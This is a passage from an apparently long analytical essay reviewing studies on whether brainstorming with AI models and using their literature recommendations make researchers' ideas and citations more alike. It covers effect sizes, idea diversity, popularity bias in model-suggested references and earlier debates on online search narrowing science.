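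The experiment changed both the comparison group and the form of contact with the model, so it can't separate their effects. A study that could would have to test people working alone and people reading one another's ideas, and give half of each group a model to question and the other half a list of its suggestions. A model could plausibly add variety to a lab whose members already think alike and reduce it among researchers who would otherwise work independently.

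### How large the effect is

To combine experiments that use different measures, researchers convert each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary within a group. This effect size is called Cohen's d, or Hedges' g when corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect is 0.33, a random score from the group with the higher average is higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time. With an effect of 0, this would happen 50% of the time, and with an effect of 0.86, 73%.

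*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled six experiments from four studies and found that working with AI lowered diversity, with an effect size of 0.863, or 0.656 without one outlier. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a smaller effect, reported as 0.334 in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026).

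The larger estimate is based on a narrow selection of studies, which includes only one of the four experiments in the table above, the one by Doshi and Hauser. Holzner and colleagues required separate groups of people with and without AI, which rules out the comparison with cards. They used Ashkinaze and colleagues' data to compare the creativity of people and AI but left it out of the diversity analysis, so the estimate omits the main contrary result. One of the four studies in the estimate also appears, from their list of studies, to have compared stories by people with stories by models, rather than people with and without help. That would measure how varied models' stories are when the models work alone.

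The smaller estimate covers a broader range of situations, including essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, as Dolan explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Some of the later work presumably involved no AI, which would dilute the effect. The mix of tasks matters too. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they had an open-ended task, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Research questions are usually closer to the first kind of task.

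For a typical creative task, 0.334 is the more credible figure because it draws on many more studies. It may be too low for research ideas if the difference between tasks is real. Both estimates are averages, so they don't show how many people would end up with the same idea.

The benefits for individuals vary even more. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis of Lee and Chung's original data and confirmed gains in rated creativity of 0.32 to 1.88. The average across studies is lower. Holzner and colleagues' analysis puts it at 0.27. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* pools 44 studies and reports an average of 0.54, with larger gains for non-experts than for experts.

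Researchers might benefit less from brainstorming with a model, and lose more diversity, than the people in most of these experiments. Holzner and colleagues found a clear individual gain for laypeople (0.65) but none for participants they classed as academic (−0.06), whose ideas also became much less diverse (−1.26). I wouldn't put much weight on the last number, because the academic category seems to contain only two of the diversity studies, and one of them is the comparison between human and model stories. The other is more relevant, since its 310 participants wrote research proposals with or without ideas from GPT-4.

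### Why people end up with the same idea

Psychologists call the tendency to get stuck on an example fixation. Someone who has seen one solution to a design problem often reproduces its features, even if they don't suit the problem. Fixation needn't make a community converge, because people who see different examples get stuck on different ones. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their findings resemble fixation, "amplified by the scale and synchronicity" of AI use. With a shared model, many people see nearly the same example at about the same time.

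Doshi and Hauser found some evidence of this. The stories of writers with access to GPT-4 were about 5% more similar to an AI idea than unaided stories were. (For writers who hadn't requested an idea, the comparison used a random one on the same topic.)

Anderson and colleagues argue that fixation was not the cause, because it would have made each person's own list less varied, which they did not find. Their result is evidence against people seizing on one suggestion and being unable to think past it. But people could also have adopted several of the model's suggestions, each quite different, which would have kept their own lists varied. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest narrowing.

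Similar prompts are another cause. In the card experiment, 31 of the 36 people originally recruited pasted the task's wording straight into ChatGPT. Meincke and colleagues also found that participants often used similar prompts. Giving everyone the same written task encourages this. Researchers would phrase their own questions, but two who want a thesis topic in the same subfield may well ask in nearly the same way. It isn't clear how much different phrasing would help, since Anderson and colleagues found no detectable difference in similarity between people who tried more creative prompts and those who copied the task.

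People may also stop searching once they have an acceptable answer. A chatbot's reply to a question about toys is already an idea for a toy, whereas two people who draw the card "Turn it upside down" have to interpret it and will probably go in different directions. Anderson and colleagues call this a difference in inferential distance, the amount of thinking needed to turn a suggestion into a finished idea. Participants gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for the ideas they produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64% for those they produced with the cards. One said that ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off".

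Only one participant copied an entire response without editing it, and many mixed the model's ideas with their own. But the toy task called for only one idea, so a person who accepted the first good suggestion added nothing else to the group's variety. In a task that calls for many ideas, that suggestion would be one item on a list. This difference may partly explain why Meincke and colleagues found so much more overlap. Research is closer to the toy task in this respect, since few people can pursue ten projects at once.

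### After people stop using the model

In some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled, participants did a new creative task after they had finished working with AI. Their ideas still tended to be more alike than those of people who hadn't used AI. Only a few studies tested this, and de Rooij and Biskjaer describe the evidence as preliminary.

How serious a carry-over would be depends on its cause. If people only remember the model's suggestions, the effect should be strongest on related topics and fade with time. A lasting change in how they look for ideas would be more serious, because it could affect researchers even after they stopped using models. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test people on unrelated problems weeks or months later and compare them with people who had practised just as much without AI.

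There is also evidence of convergence outside the laboratory. Johnson, Duckworth and Green compared college admissions essays that 372,793 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. Other things may have changed over that period, but three controlled experiments produced the same pattern. Applicants have a strong reason to stand out and normally have far longer than eight minutes, so unmotivated volunteers and trivial tasks can't fully explain the convergence.

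### From short tasks to research projects

These experiments assigned access to a model at random, so the changes can be attributed to that access. People's ideas became more alike even though they were free to ignore the model's suggestions. Researchers would also have trouble noticing the overlap, since they can't see the projects that strangers in their field are about to start.

Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 144 seconds on each response, whereas researchers may spend months reading, talking to colleagues and running pilot studies before they choose a project. Any of these steps can lead them to drop an idea or show that another group has already tried it. Researchers also bring different questions to the model. Experiments that give everyone the same task therefore probably overstate how much consulting a model once would make researchers' choices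 converge.

A participant in a brainstorming experiment is done after submitting an idea, but a researcher who picks a direction may apply for grants, hire students and buy equipment for it. Even a small shift in those first choices could last for years. Researchers can also go back to the model when they choose a method, interpret a result or plan the next study, and a one-off brainstorming task doesn't capture the combined effect of those consultations.

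Another limitation is that all four experiments in the table used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Azad and Baten found that newer models' answers are still less varied than people's, so the conditions for convergence remain. But working with a current model for a week is very different from being a writer who reads a three-sentence summary.

The most direct test would be to give a random half of a group of new doctoral students access to a model and compare everyone's projects a year later. This would be hard to run now, because few students would agree to go without a model for a year, and those who did would still talk to supervisors and colleagues who use one.

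## How model-generated research ideas differ from researchers' own

Several studies have compared research proposals written by models with researchers' own ideas. The models mostly worked without human guidance, so the results describe the suggestions a researcher would receive, not the projects researchers would choose.

### Novel ideas and many repeats

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a project idea on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Every idea followed the same template, and a model rewrote them in one style so that reviewers couldn't easily recognize the source. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written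 ideas, reviewed them.

The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of ten for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The two sets did not clearly differ in feasibility or overall quality. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 (5%) were distinct at the 0.8 similarity threshold, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing. There is no human baseline for comparison, but the result suggests that prompting the same model repeatedly soon produces few new ideas.

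Zhong and colleagues found a similar limit with newer models. They enlarged sets of 300 proposals up to 17-fold and counted how many ideas from recent human papers the proposals matched. The count rose slowly and then levelled off.

The reviewers didn't see the repetition because they read only the top-ranked ideas left after the system removed duplicates. An ordinary chatbot doesn't filter out duplicates, so a researcher who asks it for an idea is more likely to get a common one.

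High novelty scores were also a poor guide to how the projects turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either one of the model's ideas or one of the human ideas. The projects took 103 hours on average. Other researchers then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Compared with the original reviews of the ideas, the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones, and the model's lead in novelty disappeared. The human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance.

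### What kinds of ideas models propose

Both groups in that study worked on the same seven topics, so it reveals little about what kinds of projects models tend to suggest. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They started with 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the multidisciplinary journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified the few earlier works that had most directly shaped it. Chen and colleagues gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each for one new idea.

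Each idea had a motivation, which is the gap that makes the project worth doing, and a method for filling that gap. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the motivations into seven categories, such as an unexplained result, missing evidence, high costs, or separate literatures that someone could link. It also sorted the methods into seven, including formal proof, measurement, building a tool, and synthesis (integrating or unifying existing work).

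To compare the models with people, Chen and colleagues used total variation distance. If P(c) is the share of human ideas in category c and Q(c) is the share of a model's ideas, the distance is

½ × (|P(1) − Q(1)| + |P(2) − Q(2)| + … + |P(7) − Q(7)|)

This is the fraction of the model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common.

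They measured how evenly each set of ideas was spread with normalized entropy. For shares p₁ to p₇, it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₇ log p₇) / log 7

which is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into the same one.

| Measure | Human ideas | Range across nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation is to link separate literatures | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
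| Normalized entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalized entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Distance from human motivations | – | 0.348–0.521 |
| Distance from human methods | – | 0.211–0.391 |

Raising 7 to the power of the normalized entropy gives an effective number of categories. For motivations, this number is 6.1 for the human ideas and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models' ideas. The gap is smaller for methods, at 6.0 for the human ideas and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models' ideas.

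A single category can account for nearly all of the difference in motivations. For example, linking separate literatures makes up 52.2% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's motivations, 40 percentage points more than among the human ideas. This gap accounts for the model's entire distance of 0.400 from the human motivations. The model's methods differ in more ways, but synthesis still accounts for about 17 points of the 25-point difference.

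Chen and colleagues also had a model summarize each proposal in one sentence and looked at the main verb. It was "integrate" in 34% of proposals from the two models they examined this way, compared with 2% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb for 9% of the human ideas but less than 1% of the models'. The human papers more often changed one specific part of an existing approach.

An idea can fit this pattern and still be well thought out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle and avoiding generic phrasing, but 35% of their motivations would have to change category to match the distribution in the human proposals.

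Two proposals can both link separate literatures and have nothing else in common, so these categories don't show whether models lead researchers in the same direction. Comparing ideas that started from the same earlier works is more informative. On average, the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a similarity of 0.83 to each other, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. The comparison has no baseline for how similar two human teams' ideas would be if both teams read the same abstracts.

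### How much of the gap is real

The human ideas in this comparison had all survived experiments, peer review and their authors' own doubts, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Researchers may have many ideas for linking literatures that they never publish. But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If 47% of researchers' first ideas linked literatures, as with the least extreme model, those ideas would have to be about one-sixth as likely as others to get published for the share to fall to 12%.

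Each human idea also came from a published paper with its own authors, while a single model wrote 11,683 ideas. This is the right comparison for a field whose members all consult the same model, though it would be an unfair test of whether a model is as creative as one person.

The prompts are a bigger concern. The prompt for extracting the human ideas asked for each paper's innovation and how it departed from earlier work, which could make those ideas look more novel than they were. The prompt for generating new ideas described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and asked it to identify gaps across a set of papers, which could encourage models to combine what they had read.

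Chen and colleagues tested a more neutral version of the second prompt on two models. The share of ideas motivated by linking literatures fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the original wording doesn't explain much of the pattern. The task itself still might, because the neutral prompt also supplied about six related papers and asked for one coherent idea, and an obvious way to use six papers is to combine them. Giving researchers the same abstracts and instructions would show how much of the pattern comes from the task, but the study didn't do this.

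The labels seem more reliable, though perhaps less so than the reported agreement suggests. Two of the authors checked 150 of GPT-5.4-mini's annotations. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. But they could see the model's label when they judged it, which tends to raise agreement. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the nine models compared, though it doesn't seem to have made its own ideas look more human, since its motivations were the second furthest from the human ones.

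Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering made the imbalance worse in both models that Chen and colleagues tried. The share of motivations that linked literatures rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a sample of 1,000 papers, the share also rose for both models when they worked from their own summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts.

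The pattern appears in both halves of the data, but it is much stronger in machine learning.

| Source of the papers | Linking literatures, human ideas | Linking literatures, models | Synthesis, human ideas | Synthesis, models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning conferences | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| *Nature Communications* | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

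For the *Nature Communications* papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's methods were almost as evenly spread as the human ones, with a normalized entropy of 0.741 compared with 0.790. The overall percentages therefore do not generalize to every science, and the study barely covers the social sciences or humanities.

Zhong and colleagues used a different task and also found that models' ideas covered a narrower range than researchers' own. Their agents searched a large collection of papers themselves instead of receiving a few abstracts. In the field of automated research, they compared 1,136 proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with the same number of human papers. Proposals from agents that knew only their general area addressed 36 different tasks, while the human papers addressed 200.

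Agents that started from assigned topics and could read earlier proposals covered 192 tasks. They produced more distinct task-method pairs than the human papers did (3,441 compared with 2,871), but these included only about half of the human papers' pairs, weighted by how often each appeared in those papers. Another model, given similar help, wrote proposals on machine learning systems that scored 84.6 out of 100 for diversity of ideas, close to the human papers' 85.0.

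That near-tie probably makes the model's ideas look more varied, relative to the researchers' own, than they are. The model's score comes from 300 proposals and the human score from 5,188 papers, and a paper in a larger set is more likely to resemble another. Some of the 2026 papers in the human set also had help from models, which may have made them more alike.

Together, the two studies make it likely that models on their own propose a narrower range of projects than a research community does. The models' tendency to link literatures is less certain, because only Chen and colleagues measured it, and the roughly fourfold difference they found may be partly due to the task they used.

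### Borrowing solutions from other fields

Even models that tend to connect things don't seem to draw on many fields without special prompting. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for solutions to 50 biomedical research problems. Each model gave 50 solutions per problem and named the field each came from.

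Among the 150 solutions to a typical problem, the models named only seven or eight different fields, about 5% of the possible maximum. The number was about the same whether the prompt simply asked for a solution or explicitly asked for solutions from other fields. A low number is less surprising with the simpler prompt, since the obvious place to look is the problem's own field. The count treats differently worded names as different fields, so the true number may be even lower.

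Shen and colleagues tested a two-step remedy. The model first lists the objects in a problem and the relations between them, and looks for a distant field where other objects are related in the same way. It then searches that field for a solution. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body resembles an underground tank that leaks a chemical into groundwater. This analogy led the model to suggest software that hydrologists use to predict how pollution spreads.

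This roughly doubled the variety of fields. It also raised the effective number of solutions per problem, measured by the Vendi Score, to about 16, compared with 5.8 for the simple prompt and 8.3 for the request for other fields.

Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 of the new solutions with solutions from the request for other fields, and judged the new ones more novel 78% of the time. But they considered only 67% of the new solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others. Shen and colleagues also implemented one promising solution for each of four problems, and all four performed well on at least one measure. Because they chose promising solutions to implement, these results don't show how often such analogies succeed.

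This result probably differs from the finding that models link too much because that finding concerns closer links. Chen and colleagues' models were connecting papers that already belonged together, while these analogies bring in methods that people working on the problem might not know. There was no human baseline for the effective number of 16.

### Whether researchers' projects become more alike

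None of these studies followed researchers as they chose a project with a model's help. No experiment found so far tests whether researchers who consult models choose more similar projects than those who don't. The pilot with 24 researchers compared only the model's suggestions. The difference between what a model suggests and what researchers choose matters less if the model chooses the project itself, as in model-led alignment research, but elsewhere a person still decides.

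Researchers who brainstorm with the same model might still choose different ideas to pursue. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, one author picked the best of the model's ideas by hand, and 32 of the 49 choices differed from the system's. When half of the study's reviewers ranked ideas in the top or bottom quarter, the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers who disagree this much about which ideas are good would probably pick different ones from the same list. But the list would still leave out many possible projects, and a researcher who asks for just one idea may not see a list at all.

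The year-long test with new doctoral students could offer a random half of them a tool for generating project ideas and let the rest work as usual, without barring anyone from using models. It would measure an effect on real choices, though a smaller one than the effect of using a model, because some students would ignore the tool and some in the other group would use a chatbot anyway.

A natural measure is the number of pairs of researchers who start on the same direction. In the hypothetical field with 100 directions, 50 researchers who chose without the model would form about 12 matching pairs out of 1,225. If all 50 used the model, they would form more than 60, an increase that would be easy to detect. If only half used it, the expected number would be about 26, and a study of that size could fail to detect the difference. Experts who don't know which group each project came from would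 have to judge whether two projects share a direction.

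## Which papers and authors models recommend

Researchers also ask models what to read. Feng and Liu describe a workflow in which the researcher supplies the question and AI agents survey the literature. The reading list still influences the researcher's choice of direction. People find open problems in the limitations and disagreements of the papers they read, borrow methods from them, and assume that a gap is still open if nothing on the list fills it. Two researchers who start from the same twenty papers will therefore notice many of the same gaps, even if no model proposes a project to them.

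When researchers don't work from a shared list, their reading is quite personal. *MUSES* (2026) tried to predict which new sources would appear in a researcher's next paper. Searches based on the researcher's own history found at least one of them in the top 100 results in 30% to 37% of cases, compared with 5% for a ranking by popularity. The histories of other people working on similar topics were much less useful for prediction than the researcher's own. If a tool recommended the same well-known papers to everyone, some of this variety could disappear.

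The main worry is popularity bias, a tendency to recommend well-known work more often than its relevance warrants. The bias can come from the model's training data or from its search results.

### Recall, search and the feedback loop

A model without a search tool has to produce references from memory. Highly cited papers appear in many reference lists, so their titles occur more often in the training data and the model can reproduce them more reliably. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) offer this as a plausible explanation for the bias toward highly cited papers they found in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. If a paper appeared only a few times in the training data, the model is less able to recall its title and may invent a similar one.

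With live search, the ranking matters more because the model usually reads only the first results. If the ranking rewards citations, those will be famous papers. Some systems also follow the bibliographies of the papers they find. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, built one that could retrieve over 80% of the references in a computer science paper, up from less than 20% with keyword search alone. But following bibliographies can't lead to an uncited paper, and it is more likely to reach a paper cited fifty times than one cited twice.

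Either route can create a feedback loop. When a researcher cites a paper that a model recommended, the paper's citation count rises. Search engines that use the count then rank the paper higher, and the next model's training data includes more documents that mention it. Sociologists call the older, human version the Matthew effect, in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many.

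The loop increases a popular paper's share of citations only if models recommend popular papers more than in proportion to their citation counts. Suppose two equally relevant papers have 60 and 40 citations, and models' recommendations determine which paper gets each of the next 100. If the chance of a recommendation is proportional to the citation count, the first paper gets about 60 of them and its share stays at about 60%. If the chance is proportional to the square of the count, the first paper gets about 69 and its share rises to 65%, then to 69% after another 100 citations.

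Algaba and colleagues warn about such a loop but didn't measure it. Measuring it would require following researchers long enough to see which recommended papers they cite and whether later models recommend those papers more often.

### How popular the recommended papers are

For their main experiment, Algaba and colleagues took 166 machine learning papers that first appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave GPT-4 each paper's abstract and introduction with the citations replaced by numbers, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. About 64% of the references it suggested existed. When the researchers pointed out the invented ones and asked for replacements, the figure rose to about 87%.

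When GPT-4 suggested references for 166 papers, the suggestions that were real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the papers' authors had chosen. The gap remained after controls for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results, although their training data may have included the 166 papers.

Excluding references that don't exist could create part of this gap. An invented paper has no citation count, and GPT-4 was more likely to invent one where the human authors had cited something obscure. The remaining references are therefore skewed towards famous papers.

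Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) took this problem into account in a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They asked GPT-4o for references for 10,000 papers from many fields, and about 43% of its nearly 275,000 suggestions matched a real record. They compared the real ones with an equal number of the most cited references in each paper's own list, and GPT-4o's were still more highly cited. About 90% of the real suggestions were in the top 10% by citations for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the human references.

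Newer models also favor highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed individual citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025 and asked six models, including GPT-5.1, to write replacements with real references. The models' references were cited up to 4.5 times as often as the human ones. The gap was largest for citations that supported a claim and much smaller for those that disputed or contrasted with earlier work, where two models chose slightly less cited papers than people did.

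Better recall may even strengthen the bias toward highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the references it could confirm had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had the two highest medians, and the two models that invented references most often had the lowest. A typical paper in the four fields has 50 to 100 citations, but comparing the medians with that figure exaggerates the bias, since researchers also cite papers that are better known than average.

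### Biases by age, team size, country and author

Results differ on whether models favour old or new work. In the 10,000-paper study, the real papers that models recommended had the same median publication year as the human references. In Liu and colleagues' test, the models' references for contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's. This could be partly because the latest work was missing from the models' training data, but the pattern persisted among papers old enough to have been included.

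Models more consistently favour papers by small teams. The real papers GPT-4o suggested mostly had one to three authors, while human references typically had two to six. Algaba and colleagues expected this because a long list of names is harder to reproduce correctly. In Liu and colleagues' test, the difference was largest for background citations, where people often cite papers by big consortia.

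The evidence on country and gender is more mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports gender and majority bias in how models select references, but it also summarizes earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who found weaker biases by country, gender and ethnicity in models' recommendations than in real citations. A model's list can therefore favour famous papers and still be somewhat fairer than human lists in other respects.

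Models also recommend fewer papers by people the author knows. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could place in a network of co-authors, work by the author or a direct collaborator made up 7% to 10% of the citations people chose and at most 1.6% of those the models chose. A researcher whose reading comes mostly from colleagues could find a model's list quite different.

### Separating popularity from relevance

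Famous papers are often famous for good reason, so a high citation count doesn't prove that a recommendation is biased. The models' suggestions fit the topic. In the 10,000-paper study, the titles GPT-4o suggested were about as close in meaning to each paper as the titles in its own reference list, and much closer than those cited in a random paper from the same field.

Popularity bias would show up in the choice among relevant papers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested whether citation counts help predict which of these papers review articles cite. It made predictions with a system that finds papers by meaning, then moved highly cited papers up the ranking. This generally made the predictions worse, as did moving up recent papers. Among papers on the same topic, popularity therefore seems to be a poor guide to what someone writing a review will want. This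 supports the view that models overweight popularity, although a newcomer looking for the standard papers may have different needs.

Human reference lists are an imperfect standard too. Sahu and colleagues had a language model judge how relevant each reference was to the paper citing it. It rated 51% of the human references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers their best ranking methods selected. People were also 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a co-author. However, the judge was given only the title and abstract of each reference, so it probably underrated standard tools and foundational papers that authors have good reason to cite. It may also favor the same kinds of papers as the AI systems it was judging.

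*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates models' own citation preferences from the effects of search rankings and visible prestige. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each prompt, they drew 30 of the papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece citing no more than ten. The models saw real titles and abstracts, but with invented author names, random years and no citation counts.

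Each of the eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still chose the same papers repeatedly. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the choice had been random. Each model never cited between two and 20 of the papers, although each paper was an option about 30 times. The most-cited papers were also similar across companies. An even mixture of all eleven models removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists, and the best mixture still left about 55%.

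The models favoured papers about core methods and theory over applied ones. In a test of GPT-5 mini, rewording the abstracts made almost no difference to its choices, so they depended on the content. Models may still have learned from real citations which topics get cited. The invented surnames had a small effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how often GPT-5 mini cited each paper.

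Eight experts who chose from some of the same sets of 30 showed no detectable shared preference. One person completed 41 of their 53 prompts, which weakens this evidence. Excluding that person didn't change the result but left only 12 prompts. Choices that look random aren't necessarily better, but they would spread a field's attention over more papers.

Alemohammad and colleagues also ran 12 rounds in which papers written by the models joined the pool. This setup resembles the feedback loop, but being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again, so the rounds don't test whether the loop exists.

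### What search agents find

Deep Research tools search the web for many minutes and write a report with references, so they should depend less on memory, but their coverage is still poor. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys, and three newer agents found at most 25%. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested agents on a narrower task, finding measurements of one heart protein. Coverage was better, but the leading agent still missed about half of the references on an expert list.

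Incomplete lists narrow a field only if they all omit the same papers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) ran the same question three times through each of the Deep Research tools of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Of the 157 papers cited across the nine reports, three appeared in every report and 136 came from only one of the three tools. Algaba's first study found that repeated lists from GPT-4 overlapped by 17% on average. Random variation between runs therefore offsets some of the models' shared preference.

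That comparison covers only one question, and the variation is greatest when a tool has thousands of papers to choose from. The comparison also doesn't rule out popularity bias, since nine different lists could all consist of well-known papers. Most of the direct evidence for that bias comes from models working from memory, so its size in current search agents is uncertain.

### Evidence that users cite more widely

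*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined what researchers read and cite, rather than what models suggest, and found no shift towards famous work.

They first used records of 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a preprint server. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people opened through Bing before and after that date, and subtracted the change among people who came from Google:

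effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

If all arXiv readers had moved to newer papers in 2023, that trend would have affected both terms of the subtraction and cancelled out. After the subtraction, Bing users still opened 26.3% more books, slightly newer documents (by 0.18 years) and papers with fewer citations.

They then examined the references in preprints. They used a detector to find signs of AI-written text in abstracts, and treated an author's first flagged preprint as the point when that author adopted a model. Compared with authors who hadn't adopted models, adopters then cited 11.9% more books, their references were 0.379 years younger on average, and the papers they cited had 2.34% lower citation impact.

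Kusumegi and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish that the models caused these changes. The detector identifies people who use a model to write, and they may not use one to find papers. Adopters posted considerably more preprints afterwards, so some may have been moving into new topics with a younger literature. The fall in citation impact is small, and on SSRN, one of the three preprint servers, it was indistinguishable from zero. The data end in mid-2024, before Deep Research tools existed. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that early adoption didn't push authors strongly towards famous papers.

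### How a wider list can narrow a field

The two sets of findings use different baselines. Algaba's studies compare a model's suggestions with the finished reference list of a published paper, while Kusumegi and colleagues compare authors with their own earlier habits. Researchers also choose which suggestions to keep. If six of the ten papers a model suggests are famous, a researcher may already know those six and would have cited them anyway, so only the other four change what they read. A list biased towards famous papers can therefore still make the researcher's references less famous on average.

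Each person's reading can be varied and still overlap with everyone else's, as with the lists of ideas people made with ChatGPT. This also matters in the older debate about online journals. Suppose four researchers each work in a different subfield. Without a model, each reads the five most cited papers in their own subfield, which have 1,000 citations each. A model then recommends the same eight papers to all of them, two from each subfield, with 600 citations each. Equally relevant papers in those subfields typically have 100 citations, so the recommendations are biased towards popular work. Each researcher now reads all eight, plus two of their original five.

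| | Without the model | With the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers each researcher reads | 5 | 10 |
| Subfields each researcher reads about | 1 | 4 |
| Average citations per paper on a list | 1,000 | 680 |
| Different papers the group reads | 20 | 16 |
| Papers that any two researchers share | 0 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Effective number of papers | 20 | 12 |

The last row applies the formula for the effective number of directions to each paper's share of the group's reading. Each researcher now reads twice as many papers, and these come from more subfields and have fewer citations. But the group reads fewer distinct papers, and its members have most of their reading in common.

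If the model had instead given each researcher eight different papers with the same citation counts and the same mix of subfields, the first three rows would be identical, but the group would read 40 different papers and no two researchers would share any. The averages that Kusumegi and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases because they describe a typical adopter's references, not the overlap between adopters. Comparing adopters' reference lists with one another would distinguish them.

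Real lists probably fall between the two extremes. Researchers ask about different topics and repeated searches return different papers, so few pairs of lists would share eight papers out of ten. But models tend to pick the same papers when they have to choose a few from the same set, and researchers in the same subfield are the most likely to draw on the same set.

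## Whether online search and AI tools have narrowed the sciences

The debate about whether search tools narrow research predates chatbots. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans compared citations in a database of 34 million articles with records of which journal issues were online. EASE's *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), a science editors' summary of his paper, reports that as more issues went online, researchers cited newer articles and drew on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that search engines and hyperlinks lead people quickly to the prevailing opinion, which speeds up agreement but may narrow the ideas they build on. The Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* also reports his warning that ideas left out of a quick consensus are soon lost.

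### Are citations becoming more concentrated?

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found the opposite trend. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received in the first few years after publication. Between papers published in 1990 and those published in 2005, the share of most-cited papers needed to account for 80% of citations rose from 24% to 33% in medicine, from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

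The choice of index doesn't explain the disagreement, because Larivière and colleagues also calculated the index Evans used, the Herfindahl index, and found that it had fallen for most of the century. The index is the sum of the squared citation shares, which also appears in the formula for the effective number of directions.

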